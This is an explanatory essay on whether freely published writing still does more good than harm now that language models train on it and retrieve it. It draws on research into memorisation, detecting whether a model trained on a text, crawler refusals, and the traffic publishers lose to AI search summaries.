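# Whether freely published writing still does more good than harm when language models can absorb and reproduce it

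## What does free publication offer, and what do language models change?

Free publication means putting writing online where anyone can read it without paying or logging in. Blogs, Wikipedia, hobby forums, many scientific papers and much journalism are published this way. The term describes access only. The author normally keeps the copyright and may add an open licence, which is a standing permission to copy and adapt the work, usually on condition that the author is credited. The Creative Commons licences are the best known.

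Developers now also use freely published writing to build language models, which are programs that generate text by predicting which word is likely to come next. Building one takes an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the open web. Services that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, answer questions that people used to take to websites. Judging whether free publication still does more good than harm requires knowing how it benefited people before language models and which of those benefits remain.

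### Why people publish for nothing

Some people publish for free because it earns them money indirectly. A free page can carry advertisements or bring its author customers, subscribers or a job, but all of these depend on people visiting the page. *Let AI Steal Your Ideas* quotes the writer of the newsletter Stratechery, who considers his ideas "economically worthless" once published and thinks the value of his business lies in his ability to keep producing new ones. That reasoning suits a writer with paying subscribers, but it applies less well to one whose income depends on visits to old pages.

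Other authors want mainly to be read. The 2024 essay *It's the End of the Web as We Know It* attributes many of the best works online to a desire to connect with a human audience and affect it. That desire can include reach, credit and influence, and an author can have one without the others. Reach is the number of people who read a text, credit is their knowing who wrote it, and influence is the difference it makes to what they think or do. A reader who adopts an argument but forgets its source has given the author influence without credit. The essayist Gwern, in *You Should Write More Online*, also counts influence on the models themselves as a reason to publish.

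Some people would keep writing without an audience. The blog post *Dance like the bots aren't watching?* (2024) describes a love of writing, even without readers, as a way to untangle one's thoughts. A private notebook gives the same benefit, so this is a reason to write but only a weak reason to publish.

Finally, free publication adds to the knowledge commons, the stock of information that everyone may use. *Creating a New Internet Bargain* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) gives as examples Wikipedia, the Internet Archive, library collections, openly licensed research and much online journalism. Someone who corrects one Wikipedia article adds a little to this stock and can draw on all the rest.

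### The exchange with search engines

For most of the web's history, a stranger was likely to find a free page through a search engine. The engine uses a crawler, a program that automatically fetches web pages and follows their links to others, and stores the results in an index. When somebody types a query, the engine ranks the indexed pages by signals such as the number and quality of the links pointing to them, and lists their titles with a line or two of text. The searcher then clicks a title to visit the page. A visit that comes from a link in a search engine, chatbot or other service is called a referral.

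Since 1994, site owners have been able to opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may fetch. Compliance is voluntary. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the text of the standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". Few owners had reason to exclude search engines, since a page outside the index was unlikely to find readers.

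Macpherson and Tumadóttir call this arrangement the old bargain. Authors and publishers supplied content, and platforms supplied acknowledgement and traffic in return. The bargain was informal. Search engines had no obligation to rank any site well, and authors changed their work to try to rank higher. *It's the End of the Web as We Know It* suggests that online recipes open with pages of reminiscence partly because time spent on a page was rumoured to affect ranking. Still, search engines provided lists of other people's pages, and users generally had to visit those pages to get what they wanted.

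A generated answer removes that need. *Yahoo CEO calls AI search an ‘existential issue’ for publishers* (Abu-Fadel, October 2026) reports that Yahoo's chief executive, Jim Lanzone, sees AI answers disrupting the exchange. Yahoo runs a search service and news sites, so he has an interest on both sides.

### One post and two routes into an answer

Suppose a piano tuner writes a blog post about keys that stick in wet weather. She explains that the felt bushings in the keys swell and that a special pair of pliers will ease them. Her name and a link to her booking page are at the top. The post can enter a model's answer through training or retrieval, and the two affect her quite differently.

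Training happens long before anyone asks the model a question. A crawler fetches a post, either for the model's developer or for Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers rely on. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* describes the next steps. Developers filter out pages they judge low-quality and often remove duplicates. They then strip menus, "next" buttons and like counts from the remaining pages, which sometimes removes the author's name too. The remaining text goes into the training corpus, the text a language model learns from.

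Software next splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. A new model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, are random, so its predictions are useless. Suppose the text so far is "keys stick because of the felt". The training program compares the model's prediction with the tuner's actual next word, "bushings", and adjusts the weights slightly to make "bushings" more probable there. It repeats this for every token in the post and in a vast number of other documents. Training is meant to produce general patterns that carry over to new sentences, but sometimes a pattern is so specific that it amounts to the text itself. This is memorisation, a model's capacity to output passages of its training text word for word or nearly so.

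Months later, somebody asks a chatbot about a sticking piano. The model generates an explanation using weights that were slightly changed by training on her post and many others. The chatbot doesn't fetch her page or link to it, so she gets neither a visit nor credit. She may have gained influence, since a few more pianos might get the right repair, but she has no practical way to find out.

In retrieval, the system fetches web pages when a user asks a question, so the model can answer from material newer than its training corpus. Usually the system sends queries to a search engine and puts the text of the top results in the model's prompt, the input from which it generates its reply. Services that work this way are called AI search. They include ChatGPT Search and Google's AI Overview, a generated answer shown above the ordinary search results. Google says the model first produces a set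 of related queries, a technique called "query fan-out". For the piano, these might concern humidity, swollen felt and the price of a repair. Google's ordinary ranking systems then find relevant pages in its search index, and the answer appears with clickable links to pages that support it.

AI search may give the tuner something in return, since a link can show her site's name and a reader may follow it. But Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, point out that supplying information to AI search need not generate a visit, because people can read the answer without opening its sources. Whether they visit depends largely on whether the answer meets their need. Two sentences may satisfy someone who wonders why a key sticks, but someone who wants to book a tuner still has to contact one.

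Retrieval also gives her more control. If she corrects a mistake in the post, the next fetch can pick up the correction, whereas a finished model's weights don't change until somebody trains it further.

OpenAI uses separate crawlers for training and search. GPTBot collects pages that may go into training, and OAI-SearchBot serves ChatGPT's search features. A site owner can block GPTBot in robots.txt and still allow OAI-SearchBot. Another program, ChatGPT-User, fetches pages in response to a user's request, and OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to it because a person started the visit. A single reply can draw on both training and retrieval, with the general explanation coming from the model's weights and a price or date from a page the system has just retrieved.

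### Four options, and whose gains count

The tuner has four options:

1. She can publish freely, to people and crawlers alike.
2. She can publish freely to people and refuse some or all crawlers.
3. She can charge for the post or require a login, which puts off casual readers as well as crawlers.
4. She can decide not to publish.

The net benefit of free publication is its gains minus its losses, and it has a definite value only when we specify whose gains and losses count and what alternative we are comparing it with. Suppose the tuner's post would have drawn 100 readers a month before chatbots and draws 40 now. That is 60 fewer than in the past and 40 more than if she did not publish. The loss may give her a fair complaint, but it does not help her decide what to do with the post, because she cannot return to the old web.

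Free publication affects authors, readers, and contributors to the knowledge commons, such as Wikipedia's volunteer editors. Readers include people who see only the chatbot's answer. It also affects third parties, who neither wrote nor read the text, like a customer whose damp house the tuner describes. The same event can help one group and hurt another. When a chatbot correctly explains the sticking key, a reader gains and the tuner may lose a visit. Molly White, who writes a newsletter on technology, sees the real threat as harm to free knowledge projects, not that more people may get knowledge in new ways.

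### One author's question and everyone's

Whether one person should publish is a separate question from what would happen if everyone published or everyone stopped, and the answers can differ.

Suppose a thousand piano tuners have each published the same repair for a sticking piano on open pages, and chatbots trained on those pages have cut each page's readers from 100 to 40. If one tuner takes her post down, the chatbots' answers stay the same because 999 descriptions remain. She doesn't regain the readers she lost, and she gives up the 40 she still had. The loss of readers is a real harm, but it gives her no reason to withhold her post, because it happens whether or not she does. If all thousand tuners had kept the repair to themselves from the start, chatbots might have had little to offer on it. Tuners might then have more paid work, but owners of sticking pianos would be worse off.

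Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, defines the general problem as one where enough people making a certain choice would avoid or reduce a serious harm, but one person's choice does not seem to make a difference. One person's choice might still matter, however, because it could be the decisive one. Imagine that a developer will offer each of 1,000 tuners $100 as soon as 500 of them withdraw, so the 500th withdrawal is decisive. If our tuner puts the chance that hers is the 500th at one in a thousand, her withdrawal has an expected value of $100 to the trade as a whole (a thousandth of $100,000), of which her own share is ten cents. The chance of being decisive therefore gives an author some reason to withdraw if she cares about the others, but hardly any if she does not. That reason is weaker still where nobody has set a threshold and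 millions of pages overlap. One could also hold that people should do their part in a joint effort even when it changes nothing, but that is a claim about fairness and needs its own defence.

Some harms do depend on the particular post. If the tuner names her customer and a chatbot repeats the name, withholding the post would have prevented the harm. Benefits must also be judged by whether they depend on the post. Influencing models is a weak reason for the tuner to publish if 999 other pages already explain the bushings, but a much stronger one for an author who has recorded something nobody else has written down.

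So far the other tuners have stood still, but one author's choice can also change what pays for the rest. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, study a platform that runs its own text generator and asks creators for permission to use their work. It pays a fraction ρ of the generator's revenue to those who agree, in proportion to what they contribute. Visitors divide their attention between the creators and the generator according to quality, and the generator's quality is α times the total quality of the work that creators have shared. A creator whose work has quality x does better by sharing whenever

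ρ > x / (X + αS)

where X is the quality of all the creators' work together and S is the quality of what the others have already shared.

Suppose three creators have work of quality 1, 2 and 2, with α = 2 and ρ = 0.3. While nobody shares, the generator has no material, and the creators receive 20, 40 and 40 per cent of the revenue. For the smallest creator the right-hand side is 1/5, which is less than 0.3, so she shares, and her income rises to about 23 per cent. The other two drop to about 29 per cent each. Their right-hand side falls from 2/5 to 2/7, which is also less than 0.3, so one of them shares, which gives the other even more reason to share. The three finish with roughly 11, 21 and 21 per cent, and the platform keeps the rest. Each made the better choice available at the time, but each ends up with about half of what they had when nobody shared.

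Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this cascade to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. The arithmetic above assumes that the quality of the work and the total number of visitors stay the same, and most authors on the open web are not offered such a payment. But a link in an AI Overview could have a similar effect if the tuner who admits crawlers takes readers from those who refuse.

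The knowledge commons has a free rider problem, because people can read what others write without contributing anything themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that political scientists ask why people keep producing public goods when the incentives favour free riding. On the web, this is surely partly because contributors got something back, whether readers, credit, customers or the pleasure of being useful to strangers. Authors who no longer get these things may have good reason to stop, and if many do, everyone who uses the commons is worse off, including the developers who need new text for their next model. Macpherson and Tumadóttir therefore want a new exchange between sites and AI firms to replace the old one.

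## How much of a published text does a model keep?

After training on the piano tuner's post, a model might be able to recite a passage word for word. It might instead have learned the content, so that it can explain swollen bushings in other words, or her style, such as a habit of dry jokes about the weather. Or the post may have had no detectable effect on the model.

A model may keep a text's exact passages, its content or its style, and these matter to different people. A recited passage can stand in for the original page, and courts have begun to rule on whether it infringes copyright. The content helps a chatbot's user and gives the author influence. Style matters most to authors whose readers come for the voice, but it is hard to trace to one text because it consists of habits that recur over many pages and that other writers share. Researchers know most about exact passages because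 they can check a model's output against the original.

### Why repeated text sticks

Training on a passage adjusts the model's weights to make that passage more probable. Later training on other documents can partly undo those adjustments. Further copies of the passage push the weights in the same direction again and restore some of what the model lost.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested this by training pairs of models on the same corpus and adding texts, including book passages and invented biographies, for one model in each pair. They inserted each text a randomly chosen number of times, from 0 to 256. More copies produced stronger memorisation, but the same number of copies had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, so memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the rest of the corpus. When the copies appeared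 only in the first quarter of training, the finished model did not retain them. Models with 8 billion parameters (weights) memorised texts from fewer copies than models with 1 billion.

The number of copies needed also depended on the test. One of the larger models gave a Wikipedia passage a measurably higher probability after training on four copies, but exact recitation began to appear only at sixteen.

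Models retained facts a little differently from wording. After training on 16 copies of a biography, an 8-billion-parameter model could fill in missing details almost perfectly when the prompt contained most of the text, but it did much worse when the prompt contained only the person's name. On the name-only test, a model trained on many differently worded versions of the biographies did better than one trained on as many identical copies. A thousand tuners who each explain the bushing repair in their own words may therefore teach it to a model more thoroughly than a thousand copies of one post would, even if the model reproduces none of their sentences.

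Models also have limited capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models and estimated that they can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure holds for larger models, one with 70 billion parameters can store about 250 billion bits. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens. For a corpus of that size, 250 billion bits is about a sixtieth of a bit per token, and storing English exactly takes at least a few bits per token. Such a model can keep only a small part of its corpus word for word, and repeated text is the most likely to be kept.

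### How much of a book can a model reproduce?

The most detailed measurements are of books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used to train models.

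The researchers took a stretch of 100 tokens from each book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They then moved ten characters forward and repeated this until the end of the book. They counted a passage as extractable if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent. Even this low threshold is hard to reach, because the probabilities of the separate tokens multiply. A model that gave every correct token a 90 per cent chance would produce all 50 only about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). As a check, the researchers ran the test on four books published after the Llama models' training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

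Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised more than any other model tested, could reproduce about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3. Memorisation varied greatly between books. Extractable passages covered effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, about 96 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 49 per cent of *The Alchemist* and 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. They covered less than 2 per cent of most of the 200 books, and less than 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, whose author was among those who sued Meta. The model could generate a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from its opening words alone.

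Coverage of the same book also varied between models of similar size. For *The Alchemist*, it was about 4 per cent in DeepSeek's model, 6 per cent in Alibaba's and 49 per cent in Llama.

These figures probably understate memorisation. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 800 tokens of *Beloved* at a time instead of 50, coverage rose from 12.5 to nearly 80 per cent. A test for exact matches also misses a passage with one word changed. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) counted near matches as well, which raised the extractable share of Wikipedia passages from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent for the model OLMo 2 32B. But the researchers had picked half of the 200 books by hand, including famous titles, so the results don't show what share of all books a model has memorised.

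Copies elsewhere on the web probably explain much of the difference in how much models memorise of each book. The seven largest models all reproduced the same passages of *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations that many websites repeat. *Speak, Memory* (2023) linked ChatGPT's and GPT-4's knowledge of novels to the novels' popularity online. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and obscure books equally often, their smaller models memorised both about equally well and their larger ones only slightly favoured the popular books, so fame seems to matter mainly because it leads to more copies. A blog post that nobody quotes is more likely to be barely memorised, like *Sandman Slim*, than extensively memorised, like *Harry Potter*.

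Commercial chatbots usually have safeguards against reciting long passages, but the safeguards don't always work. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering long, nearly verbatim passages from some deployed products, though not in every case.

### Can an author find out whether a model trained on her text?

If a model can recite a long passage, that is good evidence that the text, or a copy of it, was in the training corpus. Most texts leave no such evidence, and many developers do not disclose what they trained on, so researchers also look for weaker evidence. In one technique, DE-COP, they show a model four versions of a paragraph, the original and three machine-written paraphrases, and ask it to pick the original. If the model picks correctly more often for books published before its training data ended than for later ones, it may have trained on the earlier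 books.

Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, 2025) used DE-COP on technical books from O'Reilly Media, which puts parts of each book online for free and the rest behind a paywall. Their AUROC score is the chance that a randomly chosen earlier book has a higher recognition rate than a randomly chosen later one, so 0.5 means no difference. On the paywalled text, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.82, the smaller GPT-4o mini 0.56 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.54.

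The result suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on paywalled books, but it is far from proof. GPT-4o's score is based on 24 books, only five of which appeared after the cutoff, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96. One of the three researchers, Tim O'Reilly, heads the company that publishes the books. OpenAI may instead have trained the model on excerpts from elsewhere on the web.

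A low score doesn't prove much either. GPT-4o mini, whose training data ended at the same time as GPT-4o's, may have scored near chance because smaller models retain less of their training text. On the parts of the books that anyone could read for free, GPT-4o scored 0.64, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.93, so the test could not establish whether the model had trained on them.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. To use such a test as proof, an author must know how often it flags texts the model never saw. To find out, she would have to retrain the model without her text, which she cannot do with GPT-4o. They suggest hiding a random string, called a canary, in the page. If the author drew her string at random from a thousand candidates and the model gives it the highest probability, the chance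 of that happening by coincidence is one in a thousand.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) could make the missing comparison because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models and the order in which it used them. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair. Then they repeated a late stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with the chosen documents inserted, and compared the resulting model with the institute's own.

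One exposure to a new document made its average token about 2 per cent more probable, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85 per cent of pairs. But a test that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unseen documents detected only 3.8 per cent of documents the model had seen once. For papers from arXiv, a free archive of scientific preprints, detection rose from 6 per cent with one copy to 79 per cent with eight, though the eight-copy figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

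Training is easier to detect with several documents than with one. With thirteen pairs, the researchers had an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the set. A blogger with dozens of posts therefore has a better chance than the tuner with one, but she would still need similar texts that the model had not seen and a closely related model trained without her work. Developers of commercial models rarely supply either.

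### What does one text add?

The same experiment suggests how much a model depends on any one text. The model also assigned higher probability to arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues had held back, apparently because it had trained on other arXiv papers. That gain was 0.042 in log-probability per token, nearly twice the additional gain of 0.023 from inserting a paper itself. Most of the model's improvement on a given paper therefore came from similar papers, though it took a great many of them to produce that effect.

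Token counts also make a single author look negligible. A million words of English, about ten novels' worth, is roughly 1.3 million tokens, or about one part in eleven million of a 15-trillion-token corpus. The tuner's post, if it runs to 800 words, is one part in 14 billion.

But token share is a poor guide to the value of a text on a rare subject, because most of the corpus has no bearing on any particular question. If the tuner's post is one of a thousand about sticking keys, it makes up about a thousandth of the relevant text. If she is the only person to have described a fault in some forgotten make of piano, her post is all of it, though its share of the corpus is the same. (A few documents written for the purpose can also change a model's behaviour out of all proportion to their length.)

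Unfortunately, models are least likely to retain facts that appear on only one page. Wei and colleagues found that a single insertion could raise scores on a factual quiz, but they used a corpus 150 times smaller than Llama 3's, and memorisation weakened as the corpus grew. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a free database related to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The only account of a rare fault may therefore be more useful for retrieval than for training, because retrieval needs only one page that the search engine can find.

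The leave-one-out method measures what a text adds to a model by training the model with and without it and comparing the results. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages what the text adds over every order in which a developer could have added the texts to the corpus. The two values can differ greatly. Suppose that either of two posts is enough for a model to explain the piano repair correctly, and that a correct explanation is worth $1. Each post's leave-one-out value is zero, because the model can still learn the repair from the other post. Each post's Shapley value is 50 cents, because it adds the full $1 when it comes first, which happens in half of the possible orders, and nothing otherwise. With a thousand equally good posts, the leave-one-out value is still zero and the Shapley value is a tenth of a cent. An author who wants to know whether leaving out her post would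 make a model worse needs the leave-one-out value. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing a payment among authors.

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value are impractical for single posts in a large corpus. Leave-one-out takes an extra training run for each text, and the Shapley value takes one for every possible combination of texts. Researchers use approximations that need less computation, and *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes one attempt that prompts a language model to judge the value. But *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) warns that widely used approximations can be inaccurate, partly because they measure how well a model predicts text rather than how well it performs tasks. The evidence is firmer for large groups of texts.

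### What do models lose when many sites refuse?

Fan and colleagues applied the leave-one-out method to all sites that refused AI crawlers, as a group. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and removed every page from sites whose robots.txt disallowed those crawlers in January 2025, which cut the collection by 8 per cent. They then trained one model on the full collection and another on the reduced one. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens.

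The model trained on everything averaged 42.5 across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the one trained only on permitted pages averaged 42.8. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4 per cent of the tokens, the average was 42.6. Differences this small are probably noise. On one test the model with less data scored five points higher, and the missing data is unlikely to be the reason.

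One explanation is that a site's refusal does not remove copies of its text from other sites. Before the filtering, 0.354 per cent of documents in the collection contained a long passage matching the *New York Times*. Afterwards, 0.267 per cent still did, often because somebody had republished the article.

The loss was greater for specialist knowledge. In a longer experiment, Fan and colleagues took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it further, with or without pages from refusing sites. Adding the refusing medical sites raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of public health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. A shorter version of the experiment showed no gain on the first test and only a slight one on the second. In the main experiment, the model trained only on permitted text also answered fewer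 questions about *New York Times* articles correctly, 27.5 per cent against 28.9, but with 1,000 questions this gap could be chance.

The models were small, and larger ones can retain more rare facts, so refusals might hurt a commercial developer's models more. The starting collection also came from Common Crawl, which already leaves out sites that refuse its own crawler. The experiment therefore measures only the effect of respecting further refusals.

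Since the loss of so many sites barely affected general knowledge, one author's refusal will make no noticeable difference, except perhaps to people who ask about a subject that only she has covered. The effect of many authors refusing together depends on how easily a developer can replace their work. News publishers seem to have little leverage over training, because other sites repeat the news, while medical publishers may have more. Losing 12 per cent of the web did little harm because the remaining 88 per cent contained much of the same information. Each further refusal leaves fewer pages to supply that information, so losing most of the web could do more harm.

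## How many readers do authors lose?

The piano tuner loses a reader when reading a generated answer keeps someone from visiting her page. Training a model on her post does not by itself reduce her readership. Lost readers are hard to measure because a researcher has to know what people would have done without the answer.

According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, Business Insider's traffic from search fell by 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025. Google did not give AI Overviews to all its American users until May 2024, about two-thirds of the way through that period, so overviews may explain only part of the fall. Better evidence of their effect comes from comparing people who see overviews with similar people who don't, over the same weeks.

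### Hiding the overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, made this comparison with 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer. In January and February 2026, participants installed an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks and randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first group saw Google as usual. For the second, the extension removed AI Overviews as each page loaded and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. It redirected the third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search service. More than 95 per cent of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

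The extension also recorded when Google had tried to show an overview, even if the participant never saw it, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search in both groups. Google offered an overview on about 42 per cent of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview made 0.38 organic clicks (clicks on unpaid links to outside websites) per search, and people who didn't see it made 0.61. No organic click followed 72 per cent of searches with the overview and 54 per cent of those without it. After revising their analysis, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8 per cent.

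When Google offered no overview, the extension had nothing to remove, and the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66 times per search). This is what one would expect if the overviews caused the difference. Clicks on ads didn't change either, though they were too rare for the experiment to detect a small effect.

Nearly all the loss came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80 per cent of them. With an overview above it, the first ordinary result received 0.12 clicks per search, compared with 0.23 without one, so authors whose pages rank first seem to have the most to lose. Overviews lower down made no measurable difference. But Google chooses the position and may reserve the top for questions that a summary can answer, so moving every overview down might not bring all the clicks back.

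After the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it. Average ratings were about 4 out of 5 on all three, whether or not people had seen overviews, but about 3 in the AI Mode group. Counting all searches, that group made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for the usual version of Google. The AI Mode figures are only suggestive, because many people in that group removed the extension or found a way around it, and those who stayed may not be typical.

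Wang, Gleason and colleagues reported a second randomised experiment in August 2026, in *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*. According to Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, both experiments found that an overview cuts clicks by about 40 per cent. The first result is unlikely to be a fluke, since two teams found nearly the same number.

Agarwal and Sen's participants were paid volunteers who browsed a lot. The experiment covered only desktop computers, so the effect on phones could differ. Google has also changed its search page since then. Digiday's *Publishers brace themselves for the zero-click era amid Google’s AI search overhaul* quotes one publisher's head of audience as saying, after the May 2026 changes, that the publisher no longer considers Google "a primary referrer".

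### Why did Wikipedia lose only 5 per cent?

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured the effect of Google's AI overviews on Wikipedia by comparing its English and German editions. Google introduced overviews in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until early 2025. About 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German edition live in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The researchers compared monthly visits from search engines to the English and German versions of about 500,000 articles from December 2023 to December 2024.

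The average English article received 4,222 search visits a month before the change and 3,559 afterwards, a fall of 15.7 per cent. Overviews can't explain all of that, because visits to the German versions also fell, from 624 to 557, or 10.8 per cent. English articles kept 84.3 per cent of their visits and German articles kept 89.2 per cent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.945, so English articles lost about 5.5 per cent relative to German ones. The same comparison with French articles gives a loss of 4.8 per cent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan translate this into roughly 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia each month. (An earlier draft put the loss at about 15 per cent, and other works, such as *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), still quote that figure.)

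This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that English and German traffic would have kept moving together if Google had changed nothing, as they had in the five months before May 2024. But the estimated effect of overviews also includes the effect of anything else that affected only English readers afterwards. If Americans were turning to ChatGPT faster than Germans were, for example, part of the 5 per cent is due to ChatGPT.

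The Wikipedia figure is much smaller than 40 per cent mainly because it covers more searches. Agarwal and Sen measured the loss only on searches that showed an overview. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan averaged the loss over all search visits to English Wikipedia, including those from countries without overviews, from other search engines and from the many Google searches that showed no overview in 2024. If the whole loss fell on American readers, who supply 40 per cent of the traffic, it would be 12 to 14 per cent of their visits. A 40 per cent cut on a third of their searches would produce a loss of that size. The two results are therefore compatible, although Wikipedia may also lose less per search than other sites do.

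### What people click when they see an overview

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center took a simpler approach and observed what people did. For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, they recorded the browsing of 900 American adults throughout March 2025. The panel was designed to be nationally representative, which groups of paid volunteers generally aren't.

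Overviews appeared on 18 per cent of the panel's Google searches. People clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26 per cent of visits to pages with an overview and 16 per cent of visits to pages without one.

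Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim, because Google doesn't show overviews at random. It favours long queries and questions, and people might click less after such searches anyway. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the form of the query and each person's habits, but they couldn't adjust for everything.

When Agarwal and Sen hid the overviews in their experiment, people made an average of 0.61 clicks on searches that would have shown one and 0.66 on other searches. Because these rates are nearly the same, the overviews probably caused most of the gap that Pew observed.

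### Does ChatGPT send people to websites?

A chatbot can reduce an author's readership by replacing searches that would have led to her page, but it can also send her readers through links. Shi and colleagues studied both effects in the browsing records of American households from October 2024 to July 2025, while OpenAI was gradually opening ChatGPT Search to all users. They recorded referrals to other sites in 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1 per cent of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74 per cent of households that used ChatGPT had no recorded referral from it, compared with 10 per cent of those that used Google.

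A query is a single search, however, while a session can include many questions. A session covers a household's use of one conversation until it leaves that conversation alone for more than an hour. Each question is another chance of a visit, so ChatGPT's referral rate looks higher per session than it would per question. In July 2025, the only month with good records of individual messages, a referral followed just 1.3 per cent of messages.

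Other differences make ChatGPT's rate look worse. People use it to draft emails or do calculations, and no website loses a reader when they do. People also type a site's name into Google just to get there, which counts as a referral even though Google didn't help them discover the site. Shi and colleagues could not see what people typed, but they compared the same household's use of both services in the same week and still found a gap of 29 percentage points. Adjusting for the kind of website the household visited just before and after made little difference. Google clearly sends people to websites more often, but the ratio of nearly six to one doesn't measure how many readers ChatGPT takes away.

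How many readers authors lose depends on how many Google searches ChatGPT replaces. Households that became regular ChatGPT users searched more than expected for about a month. After 20 to 30 weeks they were searching less, by an amount equal to 39 per cent of their earlier searches. But households choose when to start using ChatGPT. Some may start because of a new job or project, which could itself change how much they search.

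In February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT Search to people without an account. This provided a better test because existing users did not choose the date. Their use of ChatGPT rose, but Shi and colleagues detected no overall change in how often they used ordinary search engines. Among households that had searched relatively little before, searches fell by about 36 per cent. The analytics firm Similarweb found that 95 per cent of ChatGPT users still use Google (Southern, 2026, *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*).

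ChatGPT sends visitors to a different mix of sites than Google does. Reference works, academic sites and software tools receive a larger share of its referrals, while the share going to sites funded by advertising is 27.5 percentage points smaller. A blogger who relies on advertisements may therefore recover less traffic from chatbots than a university archive does. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also cite earlier research by Padilla and colleagues, in which people who started using chatbots searched less and visited smaller websites less.

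AI platforms have so far sent publishers few readers compared with search engines. AdExchanger cites an estimate that all AI platforms together supply about 1 per cent of publishers' traffic. But in November 2026, more than a year after Shi and colleagues' records end, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search volume had grown to a fifth of Google's.

### Why Reddit became busier

The clearest evidence of a gain comes from Reddit. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) followed 105,012 Reddit communities from January 2024 to July 2025. They looked for a change after 15 August 2024, when Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries, including Britain and India. Their comparison group was Reddit's sexually explicit communities, which Google lists in its ordinary results but does not cite in AI Overviews.

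The non-explicit communities gained 12.0 per cent in daily comments and 12.4 per cent in daily commenters relative to the explicit ones. Small and medium-sized communities had the largest relative gains. The effect was more than twice as large in communities that share opinions and personal experience as in those that mostly share facts.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how well an overview can replace the original. Someone who wants to know the capital of France needs only the answer, but someone who wonders what it is like to live in Paris may want to read what several residents say. An overview is also a poor substitute for reading twenty parents argue over whether to buy their children a digital piano or an old upright. For questions like these, an overview that cites the discussion may attract readers to it.

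Reddit may also have had less to lose. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that Reddit doesn't usually rank near the top of Google's ordinary results but is among the sources that overviews cite most often. Wikipedia already ranks near the top, and Agarwal and Sen found the largest losses there. So an overview can take visitors from a page people would have found anyway and bring some to a page they would have missed.

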